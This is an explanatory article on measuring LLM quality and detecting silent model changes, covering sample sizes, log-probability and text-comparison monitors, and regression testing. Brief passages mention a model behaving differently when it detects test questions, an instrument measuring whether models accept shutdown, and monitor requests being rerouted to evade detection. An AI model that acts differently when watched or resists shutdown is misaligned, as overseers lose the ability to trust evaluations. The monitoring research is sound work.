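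Giving the chatbot the same tasks with and without the phrase can reduce this number. A messy bank statement tends to cause failures in both groups, and comparing the two answers to each task removes the effect of that difficulty. Miller shows that the size of the reduction depends on how strongly the paired scores are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, the firm would need about 735 tasks, each answered once with the phrase and once without. The total of 1,470 answers is half what separate tasks would require.

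Asking for several answers to each task can also help. If K is the number of answers per task in each group and δ is the effect to detect, Miller's formula for the number of tasks is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / δ²

Here σ₁² and σ₂² measure how much the answers to a single task vary by chance in each group, and ω² measures how much the phrase's true effect differs from task to task. Suppose the success rate is 90 percent on half the tasks and 30 percent on the other half, and the phrase adds five points to both. The effect is the same on every task, so ω² is zero. The firm could use about 900 tasks with one answer each per group, or about 90 tasks with ten answers each per group. Both options use the same number of answers, but the second requires someone to work out the correct result for only 90 tasks.

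Repeated answers are less useful if the phrase helps with some tasks and harms others. In the earlier example, where the phrase helped greatly with double payments but did great harm with bank charges, ω² would be about 0.11 if all five kinds of task were equally common. With 100 tasks drawn at random from this mix, the firm could reliably detect only an average effect of about nine points or more, even with unlimited repeats. It would learn more by testing each kind of task separately.

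Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes the noise from generating different answers to a question from the noise from the choice of questions. Anyone who cares only about one fixed set of questions can ignore the second kind. Wang compared models on many evaluations and found that the randomness of the answers was usually the larger source of noise when both models answered the same questions. This was true, for example, of models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval.

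| Method | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|
| Different questions, one answer each | 11 points |
| Different questions, averaged answers | 8 points |
| Same questions, one answer each | 8 points |
| Same questions, averaged answers | 2 to 4 points |

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness, because this changes the behaviour under test. A model that normally gives the right one of two possible answers 60 percent of the time will give it almost every time at zero, while a model that normally gives it 40 percent of the time will almost always be wrong. The result would therefore be a poor measure of how well the model does at its normal setting.

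Related questions can make a test look more precise than it is. Ten questions about one bank statement provide less evidence than ten questions about ten statements, because one smudged figure could spoil all ten answers. Miller found that the correct standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage was three times as large as the simple formula gave.

### Detecting a silent change

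Outsiders have to test for changes themselves because companies publish too little for anyone to check. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models to developers. Most publish detailed safety results, but none provides enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model now answering requests is the one in the safety report.

The obvious check is to repeat an evaluation every day, but this gets expensive. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) attributes the limited range of models and providers that such projects can cover to cost. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper ways to detect that a model has changed.

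Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared samples of text. They gave two services the same 25 prompts, collected about ten short answers to each, and counted the positions at which two answers had the same token. Their statistic is:

distance = similarity within A + similarity within B − 2 × similarity between A and B

For example, if two answers from the same service match at 30 percent of positions on average, and answers from different services match at 25 percent, the distance is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.25, or 0.10. To test whether chance could explain that distance, the program can shuffle the answers between the services many times and recalculate the distance each time.

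In summer 2024, the team used this test on 31 endpoints, each one model offered by one company. All were supposed to run Llama models whose weights Meta had published. Eleven produced text that differed significantly from the output of Meta's own weights. The test should have flagged only one or two by chance, so most of the differences were probably real. Some endpoints' output differed more from that of Meta's weights than a different model's would have. The test could not show whether a company had compressed the weights, retrained the model or made a mistake in its software.

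Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, needed only one token. Some services return the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens along with the answer. The researchers sent the single letter "x" again and again and recorded the logarithms of those probabilities. These wobble slightly because of rounding on the servers, so the method compares averages:

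S = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

The method works with an arbitrary prompt because retraining usually shifts most of a model's weights, which changes its probabilities even for text unrelated to the training. In a laboratory test with 290 altered copies of five small models, the method gave an altered copy a higher reading than an unaltered one 91.5 percent of the time. Comparing samples of text did so 67 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

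The team then checked 189 endpoints from ten companies every hour for more than four months. They flagged a change only if S rose far above its usual level for that endpoint and also exceeded 1.0, the level at which the tokens' probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They may have missed smaller changes because the rule was so strict.

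Open-weight models made up most of the sample, so one would expect them to account for most of the changes. Even so, OpenAI's models seem to have been steadier than average. Its 19 endpoints showed no change in a combined 6.9 years of observation, while the overall rate would have produced about six changes.

Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. When the team asked about some of the early ones, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details. Nebius added that it changes its systems regularly, which makes its seven suspected changes more believable.

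*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting model changes from the answers alone. The team developed it because only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to many companies' models, returned log probabilities. The method relies on near-ties between tokens, which also allow a rounding error to change a word.

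The program sends many random short prompts three times each at a temperature of zero and keeps those whose first token varies. Suppose one prompt leads to "eggs" half the time and "butter" the other half. Even a tiny change in the weights will probably put one token clearly ahead, so that token will appear every time. The statistic, called the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute changes in the tokens' frequencies. If "eggs" rises from 50 to 100 percent and "butter" falls from 50 to zero, the distance is 0.5.

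The researchers used up to five such prompts per endpoint and collected three new answers to each. If the model hasn't changed and two answers to a prompt are equally likely, all three new answers will match a quarter of the time, so using one prompt would give many false alarms. All five prompts would each get three matching answers in only about one in 1,000 checks.

Researchers tested 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models. On January 29, 2026, the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. This match confirms that the method can detect a complete replacement in real use, but the evidence that it can detect subtle changes comes from the laboratory.

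### Detecting a change for the worse

These three methods show that a model's output has changed, but not whether its answers have got better or worse. In one case that log-probability tracking flagged, the tokens had new names but the same probabilities, so the cause was probably a superficial change in how the software splits text. Chauvin and Le Merrer's team therefore suggest using their method as a cheap first check, followed by a proper evaluation when it detects a change.

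Kaplan's instrument, published in October 2026, measures a particular kind of behaviour, such as whether a model accepts being shut down. The statistic is the difference between two versions in the share of answers that the grader considers acceptable, and both versions answer the same questions. Kaplan also works out how small a difference the test can detect:

minimum detectable difference = 2.8 × standard error

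The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84 from the sample-size formula. With 30 questions in six wordings each, the smallest difference the two main tests could detect was about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and the behaviour. Detecting differences half that size would take four times as many questions.

Kaplan checked the method by sampling every set-up twice and comparing the two samples, between which the true difference is zero. On the main test, two of 40 such comparisons were significant, the number expected by chance at a 5 percent threshold. A firm can check its own test the same way by running the plain requests twice before it tries any phrase.

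Even when the instrument detects no difference, its results limit how large the difference could be. With reasoning on, the model trained on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful differed from a copy trained on correct advice by no more than about 3 points in either direction. This limit is more useful than a report of "no change", but it applies only with reasoning on. The harm showed clearly with reasoning off.

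The table compares the four methods. The yearly costs are the researchers' estimates for hourly checks at the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model.

| Method | Cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing samples of text | $146 a year | Often misses small changes |
| Log-probability tracking | $0.14 a year | Most endpoints do not return the probabilities |
| Near-tied prompts | $2.20 a year | Some endpoints have no usable prompts or hide the first token |
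| Kaplan's instrument | 360 answers per version for each main behaviour | Misses behaviour that the questions do not cover |

Kaplan tested only deliberate fine-tuning of two small open models, so nobody yet knows how well the instrument would detect a company's ordinary updates. The questions also look like test questions, and a model that detects a test may behave differently than it does with real users.

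### Finding the cause

Once an evaluation confirms that results have got worse, engineers look for the cause by changing one thing at a time. They can start by sending the same tasks to a pinned version (a single dated snapshot). If results have fallen under the general product name but not on the snapshot, the company has probably switched the name to new weights. If they have fallen on both, the cause is probably something other than the weights.

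Not every company makes it easy to tell which version of a model is running or to keep using the same one. All nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined use dated or numbered versions, but only five document a version that developers can pin, and only two publish a full list of which snapshot each general name currently points to. DeepSeek, for example, has pointed the name deepseek-chat to several models since May 2024. One person scored all nine companies, although a second checked the evidence behind each score.

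Engineers can test the harness by sending the same request directly to the model. This helped Anthropic in April 2026, when it quickly established that the interface developers use to reach Claude directly was unaffected. That suggested the problem was in Claude Code and related products. Outside developers can make the same comparison if they know what the harness adds to a request, but they usually can't see all of it.

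Engineers who suspect the system prompt can remove one line at a time and rerun the evaluation. This is called ablation, and Anthropic used it to find the instruction that had made Claude's answers too short. The method can miss lines that matter only in combination. If two lines each tell the model to be brief, removing either one may change nothing. Anthropic says its length instruction did harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, so testing that line in a different prompt might have found no problem. Testing many harmless lines will also produce some false alarms, so engineers should retest any suspicious line on new tasks.

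A company that suspects its training caused a difference between versions needs to repeat the training with several random seeds, because changing the seed alone can move some scores by several points. Kaplan retrained three of the models with new seeds, and the results agreed within the margin of error.

Asking each question in several wordings guards against a result that depends on one phrase. But the extra wordings add less evidence than new questions would, because a model that fails one wording will often fail the others. In Kaplan's data, this made the variance of some comparisons up to three times as large as it would have been with independent questions. In the worst case, 180 prompts gave about as much evidence as 60 unrelated ones.

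Engineers check the hardware by running the same weights and tasks on each type of machine, as OpenAI did when it investigated Codex. Kaplan's results for one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, though some or all of that variation may have been chance. Running both versions of a model on the same server eliminates differences between servers, but only people who control the servers can do that.

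### Testing an update before adopting it

A regression test is a saved set of tasks that engineers run again after every change to check that what used to work still does. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a way for businesses to use such tests on models they get from other companies. A business first writes down what the model must do, then groups its tests by what could go wrong. If an update fails any group, the business holds it back until someone has reviewed it.

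In one example, a program that writes database code must pass more than 95 percent of its functional tests, produce correctly formatted data every time and have no security violations. Separate limits matter because an update can improve the average and still break one essential task. A bookkeeping firm might accept slightly clumsier letters from a new version but reject it if it put any bank total in the wrong format.

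Chishti and colleagues tested this with 25 prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. The models handled database and login code consistently, but several had trouble with structured data. Some returned empty results, one wrote its answer in the wrong programming language, and another wrapped the data in an extra layer. An average over all the prompts could have hidden this pattern.

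Three to five runs are too few to show that a model succeeds more than 95 percent of the time. A model that succeeds only 90 percent of the time would still pass all five runs 59 percent of the time. A tester needs 59 successes in a row to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is above 95 percent. No number of tests can prove that a model will always get the format right, so a firm that needs this should use ordinary software to check the format of every answer.

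The team also saw a function from Claude Sonnet 4 pass every test one day and fail one the next, and suggested that Anthropic had changed its servers. Chance explains this equally well, because some of their identical prompts passed in one run and failed in another. They acknowledge choosing their limits by intuition and say nobody has established how many runs are enough.

A business can hold back an update only if it can keep using the old version. When a company changes the model behind a general name, its customers can detect a problem through testing only after the change has reached them. A business can then switch to another model or add its own checks, but it needs to have prepared and tested the alternative in advance.

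Companies can test their own changes gradually. After its problems in spring 2026, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also plans longer trials and a gradual release for any change that might reduce quality. A gradual release is also a fair test if the company randomly chooses which customers get the change first, because both groups then use the service at the same time for similar work.

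### What monitoring can miss

A monitor detects only faults that affect its own requests. All three changes that Anthropic blamed for the decline of Claude Code were in the harness or its settings, so hourly requests sent directly to the model would not have detected the problem. Similarly, a one-token test can't reveal that a program has started losing its earlier reasoning partway through long sessions.

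Faults that affect few requests are also hard to catch. While 0.8 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests were going to the wrong servers in August 2025, a monitor sending one request an hour would have had an 82 percent chance (0.992²⁴) of seeing no misrouted requests in a day, and a single one would barely have changed the day's average. Millions of users sending requests of every kind are much more likely to run into such a fault, but each user has little evidence that what they saw was a fault.

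Privacy rules limit how much a company can learn by reading its users' conversations, as they did for Anthropic's engineers in 2025. A report that includes the exact request, the answer and the time is therefore much more useful than a complaint that the model seems worse, because engineers can try to reproduce the problem.

Some companies' terms may also discourage outsiders from testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine either restrict benchmarking or ban some competitive uses in terms that could include benchmarking. Technical limits can also prevent some tests. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring answers of at least 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter, which made one-token checks impossible there. A company could also recognise a monitor's requests and send them to an unchanged model, though researchers have not reported any case of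 this.

Companies eventually withdraw old hosted models, and after that outsiders can't run new tests on them. An old name that still works can mislead people, because their requests may go to a different model. For example, anyone who tested "Mistral 7B" on Together AI in February 2026 to see how the old model had behaved would have got answers from its replacement.

Saved answers solve part of this problem. Kaplan recommends keeping every reply so that a better grader can mark it later. If the bookkeeper's firm had stored the old version's test answers, it could still compare them with the new version's answers to the same tasks. But it could not find out how the old version would have handled a task that wasn't in the test. If the model were open-weight, the firm could keep a copy of the weights and run the old version on new tasks.
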